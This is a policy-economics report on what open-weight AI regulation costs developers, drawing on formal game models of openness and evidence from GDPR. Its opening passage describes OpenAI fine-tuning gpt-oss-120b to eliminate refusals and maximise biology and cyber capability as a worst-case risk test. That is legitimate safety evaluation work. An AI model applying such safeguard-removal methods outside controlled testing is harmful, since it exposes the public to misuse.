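OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, is the best documented example. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that the usual tests are flawed because they measure only the version that the developer releases. The OpenAI team instead tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

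The team used OpenAI's best internal training methods. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The extra training easily cut the model's refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. But the training did not make it exceptionally dangerous by OpenAI's standards. Overall, the model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. It was slightly ahead of other open models in biology, but Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated the lead because they didn't give those models the same harmful training. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results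 contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. It remained concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the "High" threshold.

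OpenAI has not said what the evaluation cost. If the tests used a computing budget close to the hypothetical attacker's, the computing alone would cost more than The Future Society's entire estimate for a model at the 10^25 threshold. A small developer could find the evaluation hard to repeat even with enough money, because it also depended on resources that take time to acquire, such as specialised staff and an advanced training system.

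There is no known comparable example from 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial retraining before release. The law may require thorough testing, but so far most open-weight developers have not shown that they pay for it.

The cost of compliance is likely to grow as models get larger. In October 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*), which has 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Retraining a model that large takes considerably more hardware.

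It is also unclear how much testing is enough. Users can retrain, compress or edit a model, or merge it with another, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should consider the full range of such changes. But researchers have not settled how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer could therefore spend far more than OpenAI did and still not know whether its testing would satisfy a regulator.

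Some protective work has to start even earlier. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than safeguards added afterwards did. But when OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, the model's biology scores did not change substantially. If thorough filtering works, a developer needs to decide on it before the main training run, when it may not yet know whether it will publish the weights.

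### Delay and legal uncertainty

Delay may be the largest cost, especially for companies that expect to earn a lot from a new model. The Future Society assumed four months of internal evaluation for a model at the 10^25 threshold, and the second level of audit also takes several months. Much of this work can overlap with development, so it will usually delay the release by less than the total time it takes. But worst-case tests of open weights need a nearly finished model. OpenAI asked its reviewers for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which suggests the schedule limited the testing.

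Delay matters a lot to open-weight developers because they are already behind. Two more months of testing would have nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release. An API developer has more flexibility because it can start with a few customers and fix faults as they appear.

Legal uncertainty is also a bigger problem for developers who release open weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, argues that these developers could face open-ended liability for what other people do with their models and have no clear way to comply, while closed developers can more easily show that they took reasonable care. The commentary doesn't quantify the difference, but its reasoning fits the AI Act, which doesn't specify how providers should manage risk in copies they don't control.

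Smaller companies have trouble even finding out what the law requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 free tools that claim to tell developers which duties apply to them. It tested eight of them on six invented cases, including one about a company that sells API access to a general-purpose model. The tools' reports often hedged, or repeated the legal duty instead of naming a next step. One tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so many people evidently want free legal guidance. A company that can't rely on such tools has to pay lawyers or risk breaking the law.

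### Who can bear the cost

An invented example shows how much company size matters. Suppose compliance costs €5 million a year regardless of sales, and testing delays a new model by two months, during which the model would have brought in half of the company's revenue. The last row gives the maximum fine for model providers under the AI Act.

| | Firm with €50 million in annual revenue | Firm with €5 billion in annual revenue |
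|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | €5 million (10%) | €5 million (0.1%) |
| Two-month delay | €4.2 million (8.3%) | €417 million (8.3%) |
| Maximum fine | €15 million (30%) | €150 million (3%) |

As a share of revenue, the fixed cost is a hundred times larger for the small firm than for the large one. The delay costs both firms the same share of revenue, so for the large firm it costs about 83 times as much as the direct spending. These delay figures are upper limits, since customers may keep paying for the older model or buy the new one later.

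Revenue is an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. A start-up with rich investors can pay €5 million out of its capital, and a large technology group can pay for an open model out of its other businesses. An independent developer that gives its weights away is in a harder position, because the model may earn nothing to offset the cost. It also has to pay for most of the testing before release, whereas an API developer can pay for much of its monitoring out of customer fees.

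California and New York partly protect smaller companies with a revenue threshold. New York's amendment replaced a test based on computing power with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, so only developers above it have the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company just over that threshold, $5 million would be 1% of revenue. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold. The firm with €50 million in revenue would have all of them as soon as it trained a model above the 10^25 compute threshold, and €5 million could then add noticeably to a training bill in the tens of millions.

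## What do economic models predict?

Several researchers have built formal models of how a developer weighs the compliance costs it would save by publishing weights against the income it would give up. In these models, a company with a strong product would publish its weights only if doing so saved it a very large amount in compliance costs.

### A game between a developer and an adapter

The most directly relevant work is by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They treat the release decision as a game between two companies. One is a developer that has already trained a general-purpose model. The other, called the adapter here, can improve that model for a particular use, such as legal research. The game has four steps:

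1. The regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, and what a developer pays if its model falls short.
2. The developer and the adapter agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how open to make the model, or decides not to release it.
4. The adapter improves the model or walks away.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | Openness, from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use); exactly 0 means no release |
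| θ | The openness a model needs to qualify for the exemption |
| p | What the developer pays if ω is below θ |
| α₀ and α₁ | The model's performance before and after adaptation; product revenue equals α₁ |
| δ | The developer's share of revenue from a closed model |
| ε | Indirect benefits of openness, such as reputation, per unit of revenue |
| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of revenue |

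The developer's payoff is:

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (with p charged only if ω < θ)

The first term is income, which shifts from a share of sales to indirect benefits as the model becomes more open. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with openness and performance. The third is the cost of running the model on the developer's own servers, which falls as users take over that work.

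The adapter's payoff is:

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

A more open model gives the adapter more of the revenue and makes improvements cheaper, but the adapter also pays more of the running costs. The cost of improvements is divided by openness (ω), so they become prohibitively expensive when the model is almost fully closed.

In Qiu and colleagues' equations, p, which they call a penalty, works as a compliance cost that does not apply to open models. It is much like the documentation duties that the AI Act's open-source exemption removes.

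### When the developer chooses to open

The condition for opening comes from comparing two payoffs. If the developer keeps the model closed, with ω near 0, it earns (δ − c)α₁ − p. If it opens the model just enough to qualify, with ω = θ, it avoids p and earns [εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ). Subtracting the first payoff from the second shows that opening pays only if:

p > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

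The right-hand side is the net cost of opening the model. It equals the lost sales revenue plus the cost of release, minus the indirect benefits and the savings on servers, all multiplied by how far the developer has to open the model. If p is below this cutoff, Qiu and colleagues predict that the developer will keep the model closed and pay p.

If α₀ = α₁ = 1, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the result depends on how much of the revenue the developer can keep.

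| Developer's share (δ) | Payoff if closed, before p | Payoff if open | Cutoff for p | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.87 | Opens if p is above 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.18 | 0.67 | Stays closed up to p = 0.49, then withdraws |

The developer with a 90% share releases open weights only if p would take nearly all of its profit, and it then earns 0.02. For the developer with a 50% share, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.67, but the cutoff doesn't apply because this developer would lose money by releasing open weights. It leaves the market once p exceeds the 0.49 it could earn from a closed model.

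Qiu and colleagues simplify by using the same α₁ on both sides of the comparison, even though elsewhere in their paper the adapter improves an open model more than a closed one. If the example uses their formula for the adapter's improvement, the first cutoff falls from 0.87 to about 0.80, but the second developer would still lose money by opening its model.

### What an exemption can achieve

Exempting open-weight models from a safety rule can have three kinds of result, depending on p, the cost of complying with the rule for a closed model. If p is below the cutoff, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, so the rule wastes money and nobody gets to adapt the model. Raising p increases the loss until the developer either opens the model or withdraws it.

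If the original model is weak, both companies can gain from regulation. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, α₀ is 0.1, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed and each company earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and p at 0.05, the developer opens the model, and its performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27 after adaptation. The developer then earns 0.058 and the adapter 0.109.

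The companies don't arrange this themselves because they agree on the split before the developer decides whether to open the model. Under the regulation, the adapter accepts a 97% share for the developer because it expects to receive an open model that it can improve. Without p, a developer with that share would earn 0.092 by keeping the model closed and 0.058 by opening it, so the adapter would expect a closed model and refuse the deal. With p, staying closed earns only 0.042, so the adapter can count on the developer to open the model.

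If the original model is strong, opening it moves money from the developer to the adapter, because the developer gives up sales it could have made without help and the adapter gets a good model cheaply. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta's early Llama models, which other groups used to build derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca. In this case the exemption increases openness and adaptation, but the developer would have been better off with no rule.

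Weaker models should therefore be more open even without regulation, and the paper's data on older models broadly fit this prediction. The open research model Pythia had no fully closed components, while 92% of Gemini's were closed. But this is only a correlation, and there are exceptions such as Kimi K3, a strong model with published weights.

### How much the exemption would have to be worth

With a cutoff of 0.87, the developer with a 90% share would release open weights only if the exemption saved it at least 87% of the revenue from its model. No estimate of the cost of the exempted paperwork comes close to that for a leading laboratory. The Future Society put documentation and quality management at €360,000 per model. If the exemption saved that whole amount, the developer would release the weights only if the model brought in less than about €414,000.

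Part of the reason is that opening a model is very expensive in the game. At full openness, documenting and releasing the model costs α₀, which equals the entire revenue in the example. Real release costs are probably much lower. If they were a tenth as high as in the game, the cutoff would fall from 0.87 to 0.42 and the break-even revenue would rise to about €857,000. The exemption would still matter mainly to small developers and to those that were already close to opening.

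The value of ε is also uncertain. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. They found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. Developers seem to open models largely because other companies' work with them helps improve the next generation. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how Jamison and Yu calibrated the cost of openness, but they suggest that ε in a one-period game should include benefits that arrive years later. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.6 in the original example would lower the cutoff from 0.87 to about 0.65.

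A regulator can also change θ, the openness threshold in its definition of open source. In the example, the developer with a 50% share loses money by opening if the threshold is above roughly 0.36. At a threshold of 0.2, it would open once p exceeded 0.27 and would earn 0.22. Lowering the threshold can therefore lead a developer to open its model instead of withdrawing, but the model will be less open.

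Qiu and colleagues recommend concentrating enforcement near the cutoff and scaling p with performance or running costs. If α₀ and α₁ both rise from 1 to 5, the first cutoff rises from 0.87 to 4.35, so a fixed saving on paperwork matters less as models improve. The AI Act withdraws the exemption from the most capable models, which is nearly the opposite of increasing it as models improve.

### When open and closed models have the same duties

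Qiu and colleagues do not analyse what happens when the exemption ends, so the following extension is not theirs. Suppose the developer has to pay p whether or not its model is open, as the AI Act requires for systemic-risk models. Both payoffs then fall by p, which cancels out of the comparison. Opening pays only if:

ε + c > δ + α₀/α₁

Without the exemption, the amount of p no longer affects the choice between an open and a closed model. With the exemption, the developer with a 90% share and a p of 0.88 earns 0.02 from an open model and 0.01 from a closed one, so it opens its model. Without the exemption, it would still earn 0.01 from a closed model but lose 0.86 on an open one.

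Such a rule doesn't push an open developer towards closing either, but it can stop a release altogether. With ε still at 0.15, a developer with nothing to sell and negligible release costs would earn 0.15 from a fully open model, so a duty costing 0.2 would lead it to release nothing.

In practice, the same legal duties can cost a developer one amount, pₒ, for an open model and another, p꜀, for a closed one. Releasing the weights then pays only if p꜀ − pₒ exceeds the original cutoff. Worst-case testing and liability for copies that the developer can't recall raise pₒ. Monitoring, incident handling and long-term protection of the weights raise p꜀. Nobody has measured both costs well enough to say which is larger, so the theory can't show whether the systemic-risk duties favour closed models.

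### Leaving out a region

A developer can also avoid a duty by staying out of the place that imposes it. This may appeal more to developers that give their weights away. Suppose that serving the EU requires €5 million of extra compliance work. That would be worthwhile for a developer that would earn €200 million there from its API, but not for one that would get €2 million in indirect benefits from letting Europeans use its free weights, perhaps through reputation and outside improvements.

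| What the developer offers in the EU | Income or benefit | Compliance cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | €200 million | €5 million | €195 million |
| Free weights only | €2 million | €5 million | −€3 million |
| Both, with one set of duties | €202 million | €5 million | €197 million |
| Both, if publishing weights adds €3 million in costs | €202 million | €8 million | €194 million |

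The first developer should pay for compliance, and the second should exclude the EU. The €200 million is revenue, not profit, but the API is still worth offering if its margin is above 2.5%.

The last two rows concern a developer that could offer the same model in both ways. If offering the API already requires the full €5 million in compliance spending, publishing the weights as well adds €2 million in benefits at no extra cost. The developer would sell API access in the EU but withhold the weights there only if publishing them added more than €2 million in costs. A 20% chance of the €15 million maximum fine for smaller providers would be enough, since its expected cost is €3 million.

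This calculation assumes that an exclusion removes the duty. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that recital 22 of the AI Act extends the law to providers outside the EU if their systems' output is intended for use there. The recital concerns AI systems, so it matters most for a company that runs an application abroad for European customers. For downloadable weights, the licence would also have to exclude the EU clearly enough to make someone else the provider.

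### Rules for developers and rules for adapters

The Qiu game has no measure of safety. A related paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), replaces openness with safety and examines which company the regulator should hold to a minimum standard. In its model, the developer invests in safety first and the adapter then adds more. Both earn more revenue when the product is safer, but each pays only for its own investment.

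Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, and the coefficients on revenue and costs are all 1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety, which brings the product's safety to 0.50, and each earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50. The adapter must meet that level whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop investing in safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, while the adapter does all the safety work and earns about 0.005.

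The fall is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The proof covers a game in which safety is the only attribute and costs rise with the square of the investment. In simulations that also included performance, they again found the effect when the standard was just below the unregulated level and applied mostly to the adapter.

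Stronger standards for both companies work much better in this game. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter must bring the final product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Each company benefits from the other's investment but can't trust the other to make it unless a rule requires it, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

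An exemption for open models can shift safety work, as well as paperwork, to the companies that build on them. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, for example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on an exempt open model will have safety duties that the model's developer mostly lacks. The comparison with Laufer and colleagues' game is loose, because the exemption removes documentation duties, while the game concerns minimum levels of safety. The game also doesn't distinguish between API access and open weights. A company that has the weights can inspect and retrain the model, so it may be able to repair faults that an API customer could only report.

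### Disclosure that helps competitors

A developer can also lose business if compliance requires it to publish information that competitors can use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a two-period game. In the first period, an established developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. An application company then adapts the model. In the second period, a new developer arrives with a competing model, and the application company can switch to it.

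Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, which increases its use. But the published tools and technical details also make the competitor's model cheaper to adapt later. A customer that has spent a year with the first model knows its strengths and faults, which gives it a reason to stay. The established developer keeps the customer only if this experience is worth at least as much as the help its disclosures give the competitor.

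Xu and colleagues find that the best strategy depends on how much the application company learns from using the model:

| Value of experience | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harvest | High | Full | The customer switches |
| Medium | Defend | High | Restricted | The customer stays |
| High | Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | The customer stays |

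A developer can therefore become less open with no change in the law, if keeping customers becomes worth more than attracting them with openness. This makes it hard to show that regulation led a developer to close a model, since the Defend strategy would look much the same from outside.

Requiring full openness can also backfire. Under the Dominate strategy, the developer charges a low fee at first because it expects to keep the customer. If the law requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee while it still has the business.

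In Xu and colleagues' model, with the settings from their main illustration and fairly strong learning (0.26 on their scale), the developer charges a fee of 0.5 and chooses an openness of 1.41 out of 1.5. A full-openness rule raises openness only slightly but increases the fee to 2.5. The application company's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Its second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1, because the competitor's model is now easier to adapt, but total welfare still falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, which can disappear if the application company's experience also helps it use the competitor's model.

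The AI Act doesn't require full openness, and documentation that only the AI Office can see needn't help a competitor. But a developer that uses the open-source exemption replaces some of this confidential documentation with public disclosures that competitors can read, and these could cost it more than the documentation. Xu and colleagues leave compliance costs and safety benefits out of their calculations, so their results don't show whether offering developers this exchange is good policy.

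### Competition and kinds of openness

The Qiu game has only one developer, but real developers face close competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that three developers each held more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the last year of its data. The sum of squared market shares averaged 0.35 in the final quarter, about the same as for three firms of equal size.

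Competition reduces what a developer can charge for a closed model, especially if a competitor's weights are free. In the version of the example with lower release costs, reducing the developer's share from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the cutoff from 0.42 to 0.22. An exemption is then more likely to change the decision, though competition will already have removed much of the incentive to keep the model closed.

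Competition also makes delay more expensive. The same paper found that the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a competitor's. A compliance process that adds a month could therefore affect sales much more than its direct cost suggests. None of the games discussed here includes the effect of delay. If open weights need longer testing before release, as seems likely, this omission makes releasing them look more attractive than it is.

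Treating openness as a single number causes other problems. The AI Act's exemption works more like a checklist, so a developer that publishes its weights but charges hosts for using them doesn't qualify, however much else it discloses. In the game, more openness always means less direct revenue and lower hosting costs, but this need not hold for real developers. Moonshot publishes its weights, but it also sells its own API access and seeks payment from large hosts.

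The game also makes a closed model almost impossible to adapt, which exaggerates what an adapter gains from open weights, since several developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. The adapter runs the model itself, so the game has no separate host that could take over the running costs or the compliance work. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that openness has several dimensions and that a game with more developers could give different results.

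### Safety harm and foreign rivals

The gains in the Qiu game go only to the developer and the adapter. In the example where regulation benefits both companies, their combined payoff rises by about 0.07. If opening the model caused more than 0.07 of extra harm to other people, society would be worse off.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that subtracts from its profit a share of the harm its release causes. The share depends on how much of that harm the developer has to bear. Neither paper adds this term to the Qiu game, but doing so would raise the cutoff for opening by that share of the extra harm from open release. Stricter liability would then discourage open weights even if the paperwork were free, provided that open release is the more harmful option.

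Whether releasing a model's weights does more harm than withholding them depends partly on who can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, through theft, a foreign release or other means, and that defenders with fewer resources would take about 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would then still have no substitute. Releasing the weights immediately would therefore help a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers. But it would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute.

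These times are assumed rather than measured. Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders, and open weights with and without safeguards, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. How often each is best depends heavily on the range of values used in the simulation, so the results don't support a general rule for or against open weights.

Foreign competition also matters because developers might leave a strictly regulated country. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of this argument, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules. The argument also applies poorly to the AI Act, because a company that moves its laboratory out of Europe must still comply with the Act if it wants European customers.

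A foreign open-weight release affects the safety calculation more directly. On Raschka's figures, the best open model came from China and was about three months behind the best public closed one. If that lag applied to a dangerous capability, withholding an American model would delay most attackers by months, not the year or so in Commey's baseline. The foreign release would also end the delay for attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey's calculations assume that each group finds its substitute independently.

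## What did GDPR do to market concentration?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made the market for website tools more concentrated for some months, because websites dropped small suppliers more readily than they dropped Google. Most of the increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, the year regulators began to enforce the law. The economic models above rely on assumed numbers, but GDPR is evidence of how companies reacted to a costly EU law.

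GDPR limits how organisations collect, use and share personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave companies until May 25, 2018 to comply. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU. The maximum fine is the higher of €20 million and 4% of worldwide annual revenue, somewhat above the AI Act's limits for model providers.

### How websites changed their suppliers

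Most websites load code from outside vendors that supply advertising, visitor statistics, videos or social media buttons. Many of these vendors collect personal data, so GDPR made using them legally riskier.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) is the most detailed study of what happened next. It covers 27,303 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each of the 28 EU countries, the US, Canada and the world as a whole, after removing duplicates and sites that the scanning software couldn't scan. The software opened each homepage as if it were a visitor in France and recorded which vendors' servers the page contacted. It did this 14 times between May 23 and early December 2018.

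The study compares websites before and after the GDPR deadline, with no control group. American sites weren't a clean comparison because GDPR covers those that target Europeans, and some sites changed their pages for all visitors. Johnson and colleagues scanned the sites only once before the deadline. They therefore put most weight on the first week after it, when other changes in the industry had the least time to affect the results.

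In that week, the average number of vendors per site fell by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the fall happened within days of the deadline, so most sites seem to have waited until the last minute. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. A vendor's market share is its percentage of all links between websites and vendors, so it reflects how many sites use the vendor rather than how much they pay.

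This measure can rise even if no large vendor gains a customer. In the invented example below, six vendors start with 100 website contracts between them.

| Vendor | Before | Sites drop two small vendors | All vendors lose contracts, small ones most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total contracts | 100 | 90 | 80 |
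| Sum of squared shares | 3,500 | 4,259 | 4,328 |

At first, the sum is 50² + 30² + 4 × 5² = 3,500. When sites drop vendors E and F, vendor A still has 50 contracts, but they now make up 55.6% of the market, and the sum rises by 22%. In the last column, concentration rises by 24% even though vendor A loses a tenth of its contracts. If every vendor had lost the same percentage of its contracts, the sum would not have changed.

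The last column is closest to what happened to Google and Facebook. In the first week, the proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%, and the proportion using Facebook from 50% to 45%. But smaller vendors lost more, so Google's services together grew from 28.8% to 31.9% of all links, and Facebook's grew from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by 6%.

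### Which vendors drove the increase

Advertising had both the largest fall in vendor use and the largest rise in concentration among the main types of vendor.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, first week | Concentration, first week | Vendors per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
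| Website hosting and content | −9.7% | +2.3% | +5.0% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | +4.9% | +123.6% | +56.5% |

All changes are relative to the scan just before the deadline. Concentration rose among some types of vendor, but in the first week it fell by almost 5% among vendors of customer-service chat and native advertising (ads that imitate a site's own articles), even though sites dropped vendors of both kinds.

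Johnson and colleagues also looked at sites that had used both a category's leading vendor and a competitor, and then dropped one. These sites kept Google's advertising platform 98.9% of the time, Google Analytics 93.5% of the time and Facebook 87.2% of the time, even though in 2018 neither company had joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent, which made both harder to use.

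Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among the others, which fits a response to a privacy law. It rose by 25 points both on sites with a tool for requesting consent and on sites without one, so the increase probably wasn't caused by people consenting more readily to familiar names, as economists had predicted. The websites themselves chose the large vendors, either because those vendors had better products or because they seemed legally safer.

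The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether Google and Facebook used their larger shares to charge more. A concentrated market also isn't necessarily worse for privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) points out that a merger between two trackers increases concentration but can reduce the number of companies that follow a given person.

### Why the effect faded

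By the end of 2018, the average site used about as many vendors as before GDPR. But sites had restored only a third of the vendor links they broke in the first week, and most of the recovery came from sites adding existing vendors that they had not used before.

Part of the recovery was probably ordinary growth. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and growth at that rate would account for about a fifth of the recovery. Tools for requesting consent account for only 1.4% of it.

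Weak enforcement may explain more. EU regulators did not fine anyone in this industry under GDPR until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that they lacked sufficient resources. An earlier version of Johnson and colleagues' paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), includes a formal model in which the threat of a fine works like a tax on a website's revenue. A site that sees a 10% chance of being fined 4% of its revenue expects to lose 0.4% on average. The site then gains less from using vendors, and it drops the vendors with the highest costs first. The model predicts that concentration rises and falls with the perceived likelihood of enforcement.

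Two later events support this prediction. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a revised consent system, and in spring 2021 websites faced a compliance deadline from the French privacy regulator. Vendor use fell and concentration rose around both dates.

### A much smaller estimate

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They had a full year of data from before the deadline, so they could allow for existing trends. They also found that concentration rose, but by only 1.7% (16 points from a base of 951).

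The two percentages aren't directly comparable because Johnson and colleagues' overall measure counts each Google service as a separate vendor. If they had treated Google as one company, its 28.8% share would have contributed about 829 points, far more than their total of 146. Counting Google differently doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies, because Google's combined share rose by 3.1 percentage points in the first study and by only about 0.3 points in the second.

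Where the data was collected probably explains much of the difference. Peukert and colleagues used data from servers in California, and GDPR did not legally apply to 62% of their websites, so they were largely measuring how sites treated American visitors. The 17% figure is therefore a better guide to what European users saw in the first week, but it isn't evidence of a lasting effect.

Peukert and colleagues sorted websites by where the company and its audience were located, which makes their data more useful for seeing how far GDPR reached.

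| Website's location | Audience | Does GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside services used |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% |

Websites that had no legal duty to comply also changed a little, perhaps because one version of a site is cheaper to run than two, or because their owners expected similar laws at home. Use of outside services soon returned to its earlier trend, but use of third-party cookies, which identify a returning visitor's device, stayed lower on sites that GDPR covered.

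The studies seem to disagree about which sites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues found that popular sites cut more vendors, while Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the change. This may be partly because the first study counted vendors and the second measured changes roughly in percentages. If a popular site drops 4 of its 40 vendors and a small site drops 2 of its 10, the popular site cuts more vendors but a smaller share of them (10% versus 20%).

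Visitors also moved towards larger sites. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular websites suffered more than popular ones after GDPR. The increase in concentration was strongest three to nine months after the deadline and was still visible after a year and a half. It lasted longer than the change among vendors, so the 2018 rebound doesn't mean small companies recovered everywhere.

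By contrast, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on the distribution of third-party trackers across Android apps in the UK.

Recent reviews haven't settled how large the effect was. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes that small firms' position is worsening, but it relies on the two vendor studies described above, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) is more cautious, finding that the structure of the tracking industry has stayed largely the same and that GDPR "may have inadvertently increased" the industry's concentration.

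### Apps, investment and the cost of data

Some companies may have responded to GDPR by leaving the market or never entering it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit and reduced the entry of new ones by 47%.

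The exit figure is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the deadline. Apple's store, which GDPR also affected, shrank by only about a tenth, continuing an earlier decline. Google's clean-up could therefore account for much of the apparent exit.

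The fall in new apps is better supported, because entry also roughly halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But GDPR covered both stores, so neither shows what would have happened without it. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

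Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that seems to deter only marginal products can also deter some that would have become popular. The researchers estimate that the long-run loss to consumers would be about a third of the benefit from apps, though this depends on their model of the market and doesn't count the value of better privacy.

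Investors may also have become more cautious. Johnson and colleagues cite a finding by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman that GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in EU technology firms. The effect varied with how strict the national privacy regulator was. Less investment could leave established companies with fewer new competitors, but a fall in investment is not itself a measure of concentration.

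The best evidence on costs comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026). It compares tens of thousands of EU and US firms between 2015 and 2021, using records from a global cloud-computing provider. It includes only firms that operated domestically, which gives it the clear control group that the website studies lacked. Two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing 26% less data than comparable US firms and using 15% less computing.

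Demirer and colleagues then estimated that a 22% increase in the cost of data would explain this behaviour. The estimated increase in total production costs was far smaller because data is a small part of those costs.

| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

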